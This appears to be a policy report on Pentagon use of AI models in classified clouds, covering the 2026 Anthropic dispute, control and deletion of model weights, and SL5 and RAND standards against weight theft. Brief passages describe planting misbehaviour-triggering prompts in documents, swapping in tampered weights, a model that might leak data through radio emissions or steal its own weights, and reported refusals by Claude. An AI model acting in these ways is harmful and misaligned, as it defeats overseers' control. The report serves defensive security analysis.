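On August 31, 2026, the department added Grok and ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot. OpenAI's product had gone through months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). It lets users chat, upload files, organize projects and create customized assistants, mainly for unclassified paperwork such as plans, policies and travel forms. The department said in press releases that both models cleared IL5.

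Officials who use GenAI.mil disagree about how helpful it is. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said that staff must run their work through AI at least once before bringing it to the official's office. Another said that 20 minutes with a paid Claude subscription at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. The second official also complained of being unable to connect GenAI.mil to other software or build agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks in several steps. The department, however, counts hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform. The official and the department may define "agent" differently, or some staff may have access to features that others lack.

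If Google uses the same Gemini weights on GenAI.mil and in a Secret cloud, GenAI.mil can also add a less protected copy of those weights.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

Early in 2026 the department pressed AI companies to make their models available at every classification level without the companies' usual restrictions. It already used Claude for classified work and wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to permit its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

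The department argued that "mass surveillance" and "autonomous weaponry" have many gray areas, and that it could not settle individual cases with a private company, according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026). It also argued that the military's own standards and procedures should determine how it uses the tools it buys. Anthropic said it wanted to help the United States keep its lead in AI, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the department's final offer on February 26, saying the company could not "in good conscience" agree to it.

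The next day, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally uses for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) quotes Hegseth's order, which barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The company called the designation "legally unsound" and said the law did not permit such a broad ban, according to The Nightly's *Pentagon declares Anthropic a threat to national security*. Fortune (2026) reported that the formal notice followed on March 5.

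The department relied on two laws, which led to two court cases. On August 27, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for Anthropic on the designation under a defense procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252. She found that the designation was invalid under that law and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking publicly, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

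On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one for the government on the other designation, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The court found "ample support" for the department's position, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, but the court considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send it updates. The judges also cited cases in which Claude had reportedly refused government requests, although Anthropic had later fixed those problems.

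Part of the court's reasoning would apply to almost any AI developer, because they all train their models and most want to update them. The cited refusals and Anthropic's restrictions made the government's case more specific, but the court did not require proof that the company had acted maliciously.

The two rulings left the department free to keep Claude out of its systems and contract work, but the California ruling still blocked the wider restrictions, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. On October 13, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the majority had read a law written for hostile foreign actors so broadly that it could cover any government contractor, as Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports. The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raised no broadly important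 legal question, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

OpenAI says its own contracts with the department contain similar limits. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a July 2026 statement in which OpenAI said the contracts do not allow the department to use its technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons or to make high-stakes automated decisions. Without seeing the contracts, outsiders cannot tell whether the department accepted terms from OpenAI that it refused from Anthropic, or whether OpenAI's wording leaves officials more room to decide what counts as a violation.

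### The agreements of May 2026

On May 1, 2026, the Defense Department announced agreements with SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* says that all eight "will provide resources to deploy their capabilities" at IL6 and IL7. This official release uses the label "IL7" although the department's cloud guides define no such level.

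The eight companies include model developers such as OpenAI and Google. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, described two others, Microsoft and AWS, as infrastructure companies. He also said the department wanted both "open source" and proprietary models. An agency running a model with published weights on a classified cloud does not need to keep those weights secret unless it has trained the model further on its own data.

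Some of the eight companies were probably not ready to start, because a contract does not replace security approval. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes their products as approved for both levels, but it also quotes a department spokesperson who said that some companies were still finalizing contract details. DefenseScoop warned that it was unclear whether all of them had full authorization or whether some were on faster paths toward it. The announcement did not say when the models would be available or how much, if anything, the department would pay.

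Some of the arrangements also predated the announcement. xAI had reached an agreement for classified systems by February 23, and OpenAI published details of its own agreement on February 28, according to sources cited in a July letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) to Hegseth. Counting the May agreements as eight new deployments would therefore overstate what happened that day. Warren also asked why the department had chosen Reflection, an Nvidia-backed startup that had not yet released a model to the public.

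Warren requested the full contracts, including any differences between companies, by July 20. She wrote that the department had told Congress little except that the contracts allowed all lawful operational use. She asked about surveillance, weapons and testing, but not about how the companies' model weights are protected. The department's release does not mention weight protection either.

### Moving classified work off Claude

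On February 27, Hegseth ordered the department to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the military used Claude in those operations. In March, Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to begin the transition, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

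The department missed the late-August deadline. On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said all of the work on Maven had moved "months ago". He also claimed that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than both. He offered no test results, and he had been leading the department's side of the dispute.

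On October 5, a department official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". The BBC's sources disagreed with Michael's account of the months before. Multiple people said the department was still using Claude as recently as the previous week for research, analysis, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran, and multiple sources said Claude was embedded in Maven. The sources were anonymous, so outsiders cannot check how much of the system they could see. Palantir may have switched most of Maven to other models while some functions still depended on Claude.

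Lauren Kahn, a former defense official at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the BBC that the delay showed such models "are not just plug and play". A commercial company can sometimes switch models by changing a line of code and fixing whatever breaks. On a classified network, staff must first bring in the replacement and get approval for the service that runs it. They then test whether it handles the same documents equally well, because a new model might miss a detail in a report or answer in a format the existing software cannot read.

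Michael said in September that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any supplier might fall behind its competitors. Using several models reduces that risk. It also puts more valuable files on classified servers, from different developers and possibly under different contract terms.

It remains unclear whether the department stopped using Anthropic's products completely. When an interviewer asked Michael on November 20 whether it was using Claude at all, he said it was not using Claude for "war activities", supply chain activities or the uses Anthropic prohibits, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a reposted account of a CNBC interview. He did not rule out other uses. In May, Breaking Defense had mentioned reports that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the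 ban. Michael said that month that the government was handling Mythos separately because it could find and fix software vulnerabilities.

In its October statement, the department addressed the use of Anthropic's products but did not say whether anyone had deleted the copies of Claude's weights from the classified servers.

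## Who controls the weights inside a classified cloud

When Defense Department staff stop using a model, its weights stay on the servers until someone erases them. Who could do that, and whether the developer could do anything to the weights from outside, became an issue in the 2026 lawsuits between Anthropic and the department. "Control" of a model's weights can mean any of four powers, and a different party can hold each one:

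- reading the weights, which means having them in decrypted form
- copying them, which means making a duplicate that works somewhere else
- changing them, either by altering the numbers or by putting another model in their place
- deleting them, so that no usable copy remains

A person who uses a chat assistant needs none of these powers, because the user only sends and receives text, and only the software on the server reads the weights. An administrator may be able to delete an encrypted file without being able to read it. Switching a model off doesn't delete its weights, so someone can load them again from storage.

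### From delivery to removal

The table shows who could hold each power over the weights if a developer licenses a model to an integrator that runs it on a large cloud company's IL6 infrastructure. A contract could assign some of these powers differently.

| Stage | Read | Copy | Change | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's storage | Developer | Developer | Developer, by training the model further | Developer |
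| Transfer | Whoever holds the key | Anyone handling the file, though the copy is useless without the key | Anyone handling the file, though a signature check should reveal it | Transfer staff |
| Classified storage | Whoever holds the key | Storage administrators, with the same limit | Administrators who can overwrite the file | Cloud company or integrator |
| Memory of the AI chips | The software that runs the model, and possibly administrators of the server | Anyone who can save the memory to a disk | Anyone with full control of the server | Anyone who can shut down the server, but only for the copy in memory |
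| Update | As in a new transfer | As in a new transfer | The developer trains the new model, and the host decides whether to install it | The host, for the old version |
| Removal | Whoever still has a decrypted copy or a key | The same people | The same people | The host |

The developer starts with all four powers. It can encrypt the weights and send the key separately, so the people who carry the drive cannot use them. Once someone at the other end can decrypt the file, the developer loses exclusive control over reading and copying. A copy may also remain on the unclassified machine where staff download and scan the file, and that machine is outside the classified cloud's defenses.

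Amazon says that when a developer delivers a model to the commercial version of Bedrock, it copies the model into an account that the Bedrock team runs. The developer has no access to that account, so it cannot see customers' prompts. Customers can send requests to the model but cannot download its files. Amazon therefore controls the copy, and the developer has to rely on Amazon's safeguards and their contract. A classified region may well work the same way, but a developer should confirm that it does, and especially who holds the encryption keys and which administrators can reach the servers' memory.

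Confidential computing could reduce the number of people who can read the weights in memory. The chip signs a statement identifying the software it is running, and a key server releases the decryption key only if that software is on an approved list. In an ordinary cloud, the developer could run the key server itself and stop issuing keys if the relationship ended. In a closed enclave, the key server has to be inside too, so the developer would have to trust whoever runs it or supply a sealed device that the host cannot alter.

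These protections are still a goal for the field. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts. The experts ranked confidential computing for weights and other key components fourth in importance, and developing a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth.

### What a developer can do after delivery

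The department's original case against Anthropic relied partly on the claim that the company could change or disable Claude from outside. In a March 2, 2026 memo, Michael wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" the model or alter its behavior during military operations. He also warned that Claude might degrade as Anthropic introduced new data.

The evidence in court did not support this. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic only provides the model to the department or its main contractor. Once deployed, the model is static and does not degrade by itself. Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down the model, or see the department's prompts.

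Anthropic told the federal appeals court in Washington in April that it cannot manipulate Claude on classified military networks, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon’s claims about its control over AI technology* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company also denied having any kind of "kill switch".

These facts come from Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not rebut in the California case. That makes the company's account more credible, because the government had a strong reason to challenge it and better access to the classified systems than Anthropic had. The finding covers Claude as Anthropic supplied it to the department, and another developer could have a different arrangement.

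The Defense Department has used Claude Gov through partner platforms since March 2025. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives prompts risk scores, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot intervene or affect the model's behavior. On the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's safeguards can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene.

Anthropic's limits on how the department could use Claude were therefore purely contractual. Michael accused the company of wanting a role in approving military operations. He later said he was referring to a December 2025 meeting where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them for an exception to those limits. Such a call could settle whether the contract allowed a use, but Anthropic had no technical means of blocking a use it had refused.

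OpenAI said in February 2026 that under its classified agreement, its models would run only in the cloud, it would operate the safety software around them, and cleared OpenAI staff would remain involved. Its employees may therefore have more influence over a running system than Anthropic's did, for example by adjusting a filter. But they could operate a filter without being able to copy or delete weights, so OpenAI may have no more control over the model file itself than Anthropic had.

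The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also cites a leaked internal memo, published by a news site, in which Amodei reportedly called OpenAI's "safety layer" "safety theater". He was criticizing a competitor that had just won the department's business, and the quoted remarks do not establish what access OpenAI's staff have.

### Changing a model before delivery

A developer that cannot access a deployed model can still decide what to deliver next. Each new version of Claude has its own weights and completely replaces the old one. Before the department uses a new version, the department and outside cloud providers test its security and behavior. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with earlier results and human responses. Anthropic responds to feedback but does not supervise the tests.

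The host can refuse a change that the developer offers. Testing should show whether the new version has become worse at common tasks. It is less likely to reveal hidden behavior that appears only after an unusual prompt, because the testers would have to guess the prompt. If the host keeps the old version in case the new one fails, it has two sets of weights to protect.

The appeals court majority ruled against Anthropic, finding that the company had "manipulated" Claude under the federal supply chain law by training it, before delivery, not to perform certain tasks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The ruling may not be final. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case.

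This influence affected a customer in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency. If a classified customer had the same problem and new instructions to the model did not fix it, the solution might require a new model, another round of tests and another transfer.

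### What the government's rules cover and what a contract must add

DISA gives the department ownership of the information its users put in a cloud and requires that the department be able to control the encryption keys. The ownership rule is unlikely to transfer a developer's weights to the department, because DISA wrote it to settle ownership between the department and the cloud provider. Read literally, though, the rule could cover the weights if a command rents infrastructure and its staff upload a licensed model. A developer can remove the doubt by stating in the license that it still owns the weights.

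US trade-secret law gives the developer some protection. It covers information that is valuable because others do not have it, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Secret model weights fit this description well, but a developer may weaken its claim by handing them over without confidentiality terms.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue a person or company that steals it, but does not create a right to sue over otherwise lawful activity by a federal agency. A separate criminal law forbids federal employees to disclose trade secrets they learn through their work unless legally authorized to do so. If an agency promised confidentiality and then disclosed the weights, the developer might seek compensation for a taking of its property, relying on the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*. These remedies mostly come after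 the weights are lost, and none can recover them from a foreign intelligence service.

A developer could ask for a contract that gives it control over who holds the decryption key, a record of every copy, and a ban on further training without permission. It could also ask for prompt notice of any suspected theft, the destruction of all copies when the license ends, and the right to send cleared inspectors. The department normally buys commercial software under the seller's public license, if that license is consistent with procurement law and meets the department's needs. If the public license doesn't cover these points, the developer would have to negotiate them.

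Anthropic's terms reached the department through other companies. Michael's memo refers to Anthropic's contract with "our Prime contractor". A developer in this position may have to rely on the prime contractor to enforce its rights, and the contractor may hesitate to confront its own customer.

The government can also threaten to override the developer's terms. In February 2026, Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry for national defense, to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. He designated Anthropic a supply chain risk instead.

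### Models with published weights

An agency that downloads a model with published weights has no need to keep them secret. It can read, duplicate, change and delete its copy, within the terms of the license. It also depends less on the developer. In a dispute like the one with Anthropic, it might lose technical support and future versions, but it could keep running the model it has.

The agency still has to protect the weights from tampering. An attacker could download the model, train it to give bad advice on certain subjects and try to replace the agency's copy with the altered one. Staff can detect the swap by comparing the file's hash with the one the developer published, provided they get that hash from a trustworthy source. Independent researchers can also examine the model for hidden behavior more thoroughly than they could if the weights were secret.

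But attackers can run the same file on their own computers and test the model until they find prompts that make it misbehave. They can then put those prompts in documents that the classified system is likely to read.

### A model trained on Secret documents

An agency can teach a model about the agency's work by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on agency documents. This changes the weights, and the model may memorize passages and repeat them when a user enters the right prompt.

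The Obama administration's order on classified information requires anyone who puts such information into a new form to give the result the same classification. Weights that could reproduce a Secret report would therefore need Secret handling. An official could argue that a particular model had retained nothing recoverable, but this would be hard to prove because testers cannot try every possible prompt.

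Once the weights are classified Secret, the developer's uncleared engineers can no longer receive them, even to repair the model. Nor can the developer simply take the model back when the contract ends. The weights contain both the developer's expensive training and traces of the government's secrets, so each side has a reason to keep them from the other. DISA allows the department to claim rights to additional information that a provider creates for it, to the extent the contract specifies. The parties should therefore agree on who will own the fine-tuned model before fine-tuning begins.

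Some fine-tuning methods keep the two kinds of information apart. They leave the original weights unchanged and produce a small additional set of numbers, called an adapter, which the server combines with the original weights when it runs the model. The agency can then classify and delete the adapter separately. But an adapter may be less than a hundredth the size of the model, so a bandwidth limit that would delay the theft of the full weights protects it much less. The adapter also works only with the model it was trained for, so the agency has to repeat the fine-tuning after a model update.

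Compartments make fine-tuning harder still. A model trained on reports from several compartments might reveal material from any of them to a user with access to only one. If every analyst's assistant held all of an agency's secrets, "compartmentalization goes out the window," former CIA analyst Brian Raymond said in *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026).

The usual alternative is retrieval. The agency keeps its documents in a separate library, and the system searches only those the user may see. It gives the relevant passages to the model along with the user's question. An analyst who works on Iraq, for example, would not get reports on China. The weights do not change, so they do not take on a new classification. Administrators often set these systems to erase questions and answers after each session.

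Raymond has a commercial interest in this approach because his company prepares documents for retrieval systems. His concern about compartments is still sound, since filtering documents before they reach the model is more reliable than training it to withhold information from particular users. But with retrieval, the model can draw only on the passages the search finds, while a fine-tuned model might recognize a pattern across thousands of reports.

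### Removing a withdrawn vendor's weights

On March 5, 2026, the department's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days. A component could disconnect Claude from its software and consider the order carried out while the weights remained in storage. In September, Michael said that about 90 percent had transitioned to other models, as Vincent reported, but that figure does not show how many copies of Claude had been deleted.

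To remove the model completely, staff would have to find every copy. Besides the main file in each cloud region, copies could remain in backups, virtual machine images, crash files, test systems and the drives used to bring in the weights. Any version an agency had fine-tuned would also contain most of the developer's work.

Deleting the encryption key would make the encrypted copies of the weights unreadable, though staff would still have to erase any decrypted copies. Some cloud providers keep deleted keys recoverable for a period, and DISA requires them to tell the mission owner how long that period lasts. Until it ends, someone could restore the key and use the weights again.

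Although the department can delete its own data this way without help, a developer that wants its model deleted has to ask the department, the integrator or the cloud company to delete the key, then trust that they have done so.

Anthropic might be able to send someone to watch the deletion. The department granted it a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help remove Claude if the department wanted another supplier. But an observer can confirm the deletion of only the copies the host has identified. A certificate of destruction has the same weakness unless the host has recorded every copy since delivery.

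### The copy the developer keeps

Hosting one copy of the weights securely does not protect the original, which the developer normally keeps to serve other customers, build later versions and replace a damaged copy.

Protecting the developer's original copy of the weights can matter more than protecting the copy in the classified cloud. Suppose, for illustration, that in a given year a spy has a 10 percent chance of stealing the weights from the developer and a 1 percent chance of stealing them from the classified cloud. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (0.90 × 0.99), or 10.9 percent. Making the classified cloud perfectly secure would reduce this to 10 percent, while halving the developer's risk would reduce it to about 6 percent.

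If a model has a 10 percent risk of being stolen from its developer, giving the government a copy slightly raises the total risk of theft, even if the classified host protects its copy ten times better than the developer protects the original. An isolated copy can still be useful as a clean backup if an attacker destroys or alters the developer's version.

Amodei wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to provide custom models for national security customers. If the company makes a model only for the government and never puts it on its commercial servers, a thief cannot steal it there. But the company still has to train the model before delivering it, and the training systems may keep a copy. A thief could also steal the commercial version instead, which may have many of the same capabilities.

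For the classified copy to be the only one, the developer would have to delete the original and every intermediate version saved during training. The developer could then no longer sell the model to anyone else or use it to build its next one.

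## Are the controls strong enough for a state attacker?

A classified cloud protects one copy of a model. People who call classified hosting a template want to use the same kinds of rules to protect the developer's own servers. Their argument has three premises:

1. The government designed its controls to stop state attackers, and the controls are strong enough to do it.
2. The controls work in practice.
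3. Developers can apply them where they train and use their models.

If all three are true, a developer could copy the rules as they stand. If the controls are well designed but too weak, a developer could still build stronger controls on top of them.

### Who holds which view

Full adoption would put a developer's training and research systems under IL6 or top-secret rules, with government accreditation. No one well known advocates this. The companies and agencies that put models in classified clouds mostly present this hosting as a way to use AI on secret data, and they don't generally claim that AI companies should secure their own systems the same way.

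The nearest proposal is in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* by Nevo, who led RAND's study of weight theft. Nevo wants the Defense Department or the Department of Energy to lead the construction of highly secure AI data centers, which the government would own and run with private partners, much like the Energy Department's national laboratories. The centers would probably have to be new or heavily refitted buildings, because Nevo believes that no existing facility or security plan can both make full use of frontier models and defend them against a top-priority operation by a highly capable state. The essay gives no evidence for that claim. The standard is also demanding, since a facility that could safely run finished models but not train new ones would not meet it.

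The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project at the Institute for Security and Technology, is writing a standard for Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest of RAND's five levels. It published its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. The draft builds on two sets of government rules, the NIST control catalog and Directive 705, and adds controls designed for model weights. The task force chose the catalog partly because many organizations already use it and would quickly see what was new. It wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Contributors include OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, though they do not necessarily endorse everything in the draft.

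There is no well-known case against the template as a whole either, but some of its premises face objections. Nevo's claim about existing facilities counts against the first premise. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the highest levels of protection for AI techniques to restrict ordinary research, which is a problem for the third. The experts who advised Gekker and colleagues put a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage above every technical control, which suggests they did not expect better-guarded buildings alone to solve the problem.

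These sources share contributors, so when they agree that current security falls short, their agreement should not count as independent confirmation. Nevo is also an author of the reports by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues and by Gekker and colleagues. Gekker and another employee of Irregular, a company that sells AI security assessments, contributed to the SL5 draft. Gekker and colleagues disclose that Irregular could profit if others adopt their report's recommendations.

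### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including six government specialists in information security and fourteen staff members of frontier AI companies. It listed 38 ways to help steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in, and asked how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. It then defined a security level for each class.

| Level | Attackers that a system at this level can probably stop |
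|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or are not after this target in particular |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups, which can run more than 100 of them a year |
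| SL5 | The operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

A state attacker can therefore belong to either of two classes. A country might run a standard operation against dozens of companies and reserve a top-priority one for a single model. Security that works against the standard operation could fail against the top-priority one.

Thiergart and colleagues compare a top-priority operation to 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. These people have skills years ahead of anything publicly known and can use infrastructure and secret access that their government has built up over decades. Over three years, $1 billion would come to about $333,000 per person per year, which would mostly pay for staff, while many of the tools would already exist. RAND likewise warns against judging security by the price of an attack, because a state can reuse tools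 from earlier operations.

A large country could mount an operation of this size. RAND cites a 2023 statement in which the FBI's director implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers. A team of 1,000 would be less than 1 percent of them.

RAND's findings are less certain for the strongest attackers. The experts largely agreed about what criminals can do but disagreed about states, especially about spying on radio emissions and stockpiling software flaws that nobody else knows about. The scores are for attacks on an average technology company with basic security, so they do not measure how the same operation would fare against a SCIF. RAND thinks published cases make states look weaker than they are, since many of its national security experts said most of the advanced operations they knew of had never become public.

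RAND's SL3 includes some Defense Department rules: NIST's requirements for companies that hold CUI and, eventually, the top grade of the department's certification for contractors. A contractor that meets those rules has met part of a standard for stopping criminals and insiders, two levels below SL5. IL6 is much stricter, but nobody has published an official conversion between impact levels and RAND's scale.

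AI may also let weaker attackers carry out stronger operations. On April 30, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model scored 71.4 percent on expert-level hacking tasks and completed a 32-step attack on a test network, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). *The AI Security Landscape*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, says the model had the highest success rate for the amount of text it processed across a range of the institute's tasks. RAND's scale depends heavily on how many skilled people an attacker has, so a model that can replace some of them could move a small state up a class. But stealing weights from a classified cloud takes more than breaking into a network, and AI would probably help less with recruiting an administrator or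 getting a device past the guards. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, although Nevo expects them to adopt new tools more slowly than attackers because they need evaluations and approvals.

### The three sets of rules compared

The table compares the published rules for IL6 and top-secret regions with the March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues. "Not public" means that a top-secret region may have strong protections that outsiders cannot check.

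| | IL6 | Top-secret regions | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected asset | Government information up to Secret | Government information up to Top Secret, often compartmented | Models that the developer designates, its AI research and software, and the models' inputs and outputs |
| Network | Closed enclave on SIPRNet or another approved circuit | Classified government networks, including JWICS | No outside connections, but encrypted links between the developer's own sites |
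| Building | Approved for Secret work; no SCIF needed | SCIF if the region holds compartmented information | Built to selected SCIF rules, with shielded racks for systems that process the weights |
| Staff | US citizens; administrators with access to customer data need at least a Secret clearance | Cleared US citizens, according to providers | Private vetting in five tiers; at least two top-tier people present in protected areas |
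| Keys | The department can control the keys to its stored data | Not public | Each AI chip keeps its keys where the computer that runs it cannot reach them |
| AI chips (accelerators) | Startup checks on components that support them; nothing specific to AI chips | Not public | Isolated memory, signed code, encrypted links between chips and tamper protection |
| Outbound data | Approval and monitoring for transfers to lower networks; no general bandwidth cap | Not public | Hardware limit on everything that leaves the servers holding the weights |
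| Supply chain | A plan to avoid counterfeit or malicious components; approval of outside software | Not public | NIST supply-chain guidance, tests on a sample of AI chips and screening of outside data |
| Assessor | An independent assessor, then DISA and DCSA | A security assessor, then a government authorizing official | For the building, the developer's own security chief or site manager |

The rules differ partly because agencies using CNSSI 1253 choose controls by rating how much harm a breach would do, while Thiergart and colleagues start with the $1 billion operation and ask which controls might stop it. Under CNSSI 1253, an agency does not estimate how much an attacker would spend. Every IL6 service therefore has to meet the same minimum, whether it holds a war plan or a routine Secret schedule, although officials can add protection for the war plan.

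The government appears to have considered foreign spies, since shielding against radio emissions, NSA-approved encryption and checks on employees' foreign contacts would make little sense if criminals were the only threat. This part of the first premise is well supported for buildings, staff and communications, but much less so for AI chips and bulk copying, because the published rules barely address them.

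### What the draft borrows

NIST writes many of its controls with blanks for each organization to fill in. One requires two people to approve certain actions but leaves open which ones. Thiergart and colleagues tell developers to focus this control on work with protected models and the keys to them, and to require that at least one of the two people who approve an operation on the weights hold the highest internal clearance. An engineer with a valid password could not then copy the weights to a drive without a second person's approval.

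An online copy of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has 43 controls in ten groups. The draft is deliberately incomplete. It covers work a developer has to start years in advance, such as putting up buildings, ordering chips with new features and training security staff. A developer that met all 43 controls would still need most of the controls in an existing high-security baseline.

The draft takes its building rules from Directive 705 and its accompanying standards. Protected rooms may not have windows unless a safety code requires them. Guards must respond within five minutes if protected material is out in the open, or within fifteen if staff have locked it away. A developer does not have to follow every SCIF rule. One that is mainly worried about theft of weights and encryption keys can follow fewer rules than one that also wants to prevent sabotage or keep people from overhearing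 research discussions.

Some of the draft's requirements go beyond those for an ordinary SCIF. Standard rules require an alarmed or hardened conduit only for cables that carry unencrypted traffic. The draft also requires one for cables that carry encrypted traffic from the servers holding the weights out of the protected area. Those servers must be in racks that reduce the power of radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion. Thiergart and colleagues worry about ordinary eavesdropping, but also that an advanced model might deliberately vary its own computer's radio emissions to send a message.

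The task force intends to build the complete standard on IL6 and publish a detailed comparison later. The online copy, updated on June 4, 2026, still listed that comparison as planned for a future revision, and the task force does not appear to have released it since. *SL5 Control Catalog*, an unfinished and unsigned web tool, also starts from IL6 and includes optional controls for developers who do not trust the firms that construct their buildings. Using IL6 as a base implies that the drafters consider it useful but insufficient. Until the comparison is published, nobody outside the task force can check exactly which IL6 controls it would keep, tighten or replace.

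### A boundary around the weights

An IL6 cloud has one closed boundary around its processing, storage and management. The SL5 draft puts a second, tighter boundary inside the first. The outer network holds research tools, office terminals and less sensitive models. It also contains one or more weight enclaves, small sections for the systems that need direct access to the most valuable models. Training, fine-tuning and answering questions have to happen in these enclaves.

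Suppose a researcher wants to test a new way of fine-tuning a protected model. Under the draft, it would go roughly like this:

1. The researcher writes the program on the outer network and tries it on a smaller model.
2. Other staff test and review it, then sign it cryptographically.
3. The program enters the weight enclave, where the computers refuse to run anything unsigned.
4. It fine-tunes the model and sends out a short summary of the results.

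When something goes wrong, researchers cannot open a live coding session inside the enclave to investigate. This restriction would make their work slow and frustrating, but it makes it harder for someone with a stolen account to type a command that copies the weights. When a protected model designs and runs experiments, it runs them on confined machines in the outer network, away from the weights. The task force also wants to guard against a model that tries to steal its own weights, though this first draft has no controls specifically for that.

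DISA's rules for IL6 include approval of outside software, and a mission owner could require that servers run only signed programs. But the isolation rules treat the whole cloud as one Secret environment and don't require a separate boundary around a model just because its weights are valuable.

### Slowing down a theft

The second boundary also lets a developer limit how fast data can leave. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that an attacker who takes over the software cannot raise it. RAND already includes hardware limits on output at SL4, one level lower.

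One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so sending it at 1 megabit (1 million bits) per second takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. A thief who used only a tenth of the connection, to avoid attention, would need ten times as long.

The draft does not set a figure for the limit because the right one depends on how large the model is and how much legitimate output it produces. The last column of this table roughly estimates that output, assuming that each user receives 50 tokens per second and each token takes up 4.5 bytes.

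| Limit | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Time using a tenth of the connection | Users receiving answers at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 2.5 years | About 550 |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 93 days | About 5,500 |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 9 days | About 55,000 |

A small classified service could work well with the strictest of these limits, but a public chatbot with tens of thousands of simultaneous users would need a looser one. Guards would then have less than a day to notice a theft running at the full rate the limit allows. Developers can use somewhat less of the limit by discarding the model's intermediate reasoning inside the enclave and sending only the final answer.

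Theft is still possible under this limit. The attacker in the SL5 draft has years to work, so a 93-day copying time is a serious obstacle only if someone is watching the traffic or the developer soon replaces the model. A thief could also cut the copying time to a quarter by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, with some loss of quality, but would first have to run a conversion program inside an enclave that accepts only signed code.

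Even at the strictest limit, an attacker could still send out an encryption key or a description of a training technique in a fraction of a second. An attacker could also collect large numbers of the model's answers and train an imitation on them, which is why the draft counts outputs among the assets to protect. Transfers too large for the limit have to travel on encrypted drives, so the developer needs strict rules for who can make and carry those drives.

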